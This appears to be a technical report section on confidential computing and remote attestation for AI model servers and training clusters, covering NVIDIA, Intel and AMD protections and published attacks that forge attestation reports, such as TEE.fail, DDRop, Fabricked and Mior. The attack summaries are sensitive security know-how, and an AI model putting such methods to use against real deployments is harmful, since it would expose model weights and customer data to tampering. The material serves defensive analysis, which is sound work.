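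On current servers, the protected area is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine, and even the cloud provider's administrators should not be able to read or alter it.

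NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Hopper's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region and blocks the host computer from accessing it. Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through ordinary memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first and the receiver decrypts and checks it.

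According to Gu and colleagues, the design is meant to protect against an attacker who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, reaches the GPU through the BMC, or tries to install other firmware on it. If the protection works, an intruder on the host can't overwrite the loaded weights as in the Eclypsium study. The design does not prevent an attacker from shutting the machine down. It also does not cover attackers who open the GPU's package and probe its memory, which is why NVIDIA leaves that memory unencrypted.

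The protection also doesn't cover faults in the customer's own software. A tampered copy of cuBLAS inside the confidential virtual machine would still run, and the encryption would hide it from the cloud provider's security tools. Attestation can reveal the tampering only if the measurements include the library. The table shows where each layer's measurement would appear on a machine like the one CENSUS tested.

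| Layer | Where to find its measurement |
|---|---|
| GPU's VBIOS, fuses and driver-loaded firmware | GPU report |
| Intel's TDX module and the virtual machine's firmware | CPU report |
| Driver's operating-system kernel modules | CPU-side checks, if the operator sets them up |
| PyTorch, compilers and cuBLAS | CPU-side checks, if the operator includes them |
| GPU kernels compiled while the program runs | Neither report, unless the operator adds them |
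| Weights | Neither report, unless the operator adds a digest |
| Host operating system and BMC | Neither report, because the design treats them as untrusted |

Adding a digest of the weights to an attestation report is technically simple. Intel's report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data, and a SHA-256 digest takes up only 32 bytes. But software inside the virtual machine computes that digest, so the verifier first has to establish that this software is genuine. GPU kernels are harder to cover because many are compiled only when the program runs. An operator could measure the compiler instead and rely on it to produce the right kernels.

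### What outsiders could learn about NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA has published only an outline of its confidential mode. The IBM and Ohio State researchers reconstructed the rest by modifying NVIDIA's open kernel modules to record what passed through them, intercepting calls from the closed software, and comparing the results with patents. They relied on an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum even for the order in which the GPU's security processors start.

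The researchers tested how well the GPU shuts out the host by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of control registers, which hold the chip's settings and status, 4 bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, with it on. The firewall therefore blocks nearly everything, but NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining reads were harmless.

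The researchers also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route that carries management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping data readable and changeable. An attacker on the host might use this to drop, repeat or reorder commands, which the researchers call a possible partial loss of integrity. They didn't use it to change a model's answer. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

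The route that matters most for a model carries the weights, the GPU kernels and the instructions for launching those kernels. CUDA's closed software controls this route, and the researchers could not establish its confidentiality or integrity. They offered only what they called reasoned speculation about how it must work. The study is good evidence that NVIDIA built substantial protection into the GPU, but users still largely have to trust NVIDIA to protect the model's calculations.

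### A test on Google Cloud

In early 2025, CENSUS, a Greek security company, tried to remotely attest whole servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, which it rented through a private preview on Google Cloud. Intel's service for checking both chips together didn't work there, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. The server put a digest of its connection certificate into the Intel report. The client checked that report, then requested the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate.

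In its basic checks, CENSUS calculated some measurements in advance, including one for the operating-system kernel it had installed, and found the same values in the report. It also rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports and got a matching digest. A reproducible build can therefore link a measurement to public source code.

Other parts offered no such link. Nobody outside Intel could rebuild the TDX module, which isolates the virtual machines, so outsiders had to take Intel's word for its measurement. Google provided a tool for checking the virtual machine's firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code. CENSUS also pointed out that Intel can derive the keys that certify its chips' reports and could therefore sign a false report that would pass as genuine, though CENSUS considered this unlikely.

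When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. Operators who must stay on an older driver for stability may have to wait for security fixes, and attestation would show only that they are running the version they intended.

### Approved software can still be wrong

A reference value identifies one version of a program. If NVIDIA released firmware with a mistake, every GPU running it would report the expected measurement and pass. The same would happen if an intruder altered the firmware before NVIDIA signed it, as intruders did with SolarWinds' software. Attestation, like comparing checksums, can't detect a change made at the supplier.

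A supplier could also cheat deliberately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid reports for a fake protected machine. This wouldn't necessarily let them read the contents of a genuine one that was already running. Such collusion is a more realistic concern for a government that buys foreign chips than for most companies, which already depend on the manufacturer for correct arithmetic.

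Most measurements, like a signature checked at loading, describe the code only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in a correctly measured program and changes the weights from inside the virtual machine, a new report would normally contain the same measurements as before. Asking for reports more often doesn't help unless something also measures the memory again.

Customers also need to know which machine they are connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection so that the customer checked a legitimate server but sent data to a compromised one. The attacker would not need to change the measured software, because the attestation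 report would accurately describe the legitimate server. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

### Forged reports

The sharpest challenge to attestation comes from researchers who made altered machines produce clean reports. The table lists four cases from 2025 and 2026.

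| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers faked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the host | Intel reports; reuse of another computer's NVIDIA report | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD reports | AMD released firmware fixes |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief physical visit and control of the host | Intel reports | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |
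| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware, plus an add-in device | AMD reports | AMD fixes, with updates for server makers due in December |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built equipment to physically attack server memory for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, where an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. They observed the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory and recovered a key that Intel uses to certify attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any software they liked, and Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date.

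The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They ran workloads, including a front end for a language model, without any protection. This worked because the forged Intel report made the software that was supposed to check the GPU appear trustworthy. They did not alter a model, but someone in the same position could have run altered kernels while customers saw two clean reports.

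Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, AMD plans no mitigations. A software update couldn't fix the underlying weakness anyway. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated it can't update the memory encryption on existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

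Physical attacks became easier still within a year. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small device that contains $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. Once the device is in place, the attack runs entirely in software. They gave their own malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's hardware signed the result. They suggest that data-centre staff, a supplier or a government with legal power over the site could get the necessary access.

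Fabricked and Mior are more serious in one respect, because an attacker with administrative control of the host may not need to visit the data centre. Both attacks corrupted AMD's protection while it was starting up. In Fabricked, the processor reported a successful start although part of the protection was missing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers could also switch on debugging after a virtual machine had passed attestation, then read and change its memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's equivalent test succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The Mior team tested one processor model, with modified motherboard firmware.

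SEV-SNP is meant to protect even against a host with that level of access. AMD acknowledged the flaws behind both attacks and issued fixes. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version that customers should require in an attestation report. Customers who don't update their rules may keep accepting vulnerable machines.

Attestation is still useful, because an intruder who has only replaced a library, or an administrator who has installed the wrong firmware, can't forge a report without one of these attacks. It offers weaker protection against a cloud provider's own staff or a state that can enter the building, and these are among the more likely attackers on a leading AI company.

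*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that customers implicitly trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware, but an attestation report isn't tied to any provider. Chuang and colleagues say some operators have begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines. These measures make physical attacks harder for outsiders, but they again require some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was meant to remove.

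### Publishing the measurements

Reference values for an AI service's own software have to come from the company that runs it. If the company keeps them private, customers can learn that the software matches a number, but not what it does. A public log of deployed software lets outsiders examine that software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone, is the best-known example. Under the design announced in 2024, Apple records the measurement of every production release in a log that it can add to but not rewrite undetected. It also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, along with source code for some security-critical parts. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log.

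Such a log makes a targeted attack riskier. An operator or intruder trying to give one customer an altered model server would have to either put the altered version in the log, where anyone could find it, or forge the attestation. The log doesn't establish that a release is harmless, so someone still has to study the release. The service must also measure the weights, or an attacker could change the model without changing any log entry.

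### Large training clusters

Attestation is most developed for inference services. *πCreds* reports that many companies now run language models in hardware-isolated environments. Large training runs are harder to attest because they span many servers.

The IBM and Ohio State researchers had a server with eight H100s but could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine, because their system didn't support more. *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, from Chutes, which sells AI computing, describes a later setup that puts all eight of a server's GPUs into one confidential virtual machine. Chutes says the traffic between these GPUs remains unencrypted. The host's software can't access those connections, so an attacker would need to attach a device to the circuit board. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, although TEE.fail and DDRop used the same kind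 of device, attached to memory instead.

Cloud companies have started to offer confidential computing on larger groups of machines. In May 2025, Google announced confidential H100 machines for training and inference on GPU clusters, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The announcement is evidence that the necessary components exist, but it doesn't show that any leading developer has attested a full training run. Attesting a full run would require valid reports from every server, reference values for every combination of firmware and software, protection for the network between the servers, and a way to handle machines that fail and rejoin.

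A developer would have to collect attestation reports during training and store them with the weights. A machine can attest only to what it has loaded since it last started, so a report requested months later couldn't show which compiler or numerical library produced the model.
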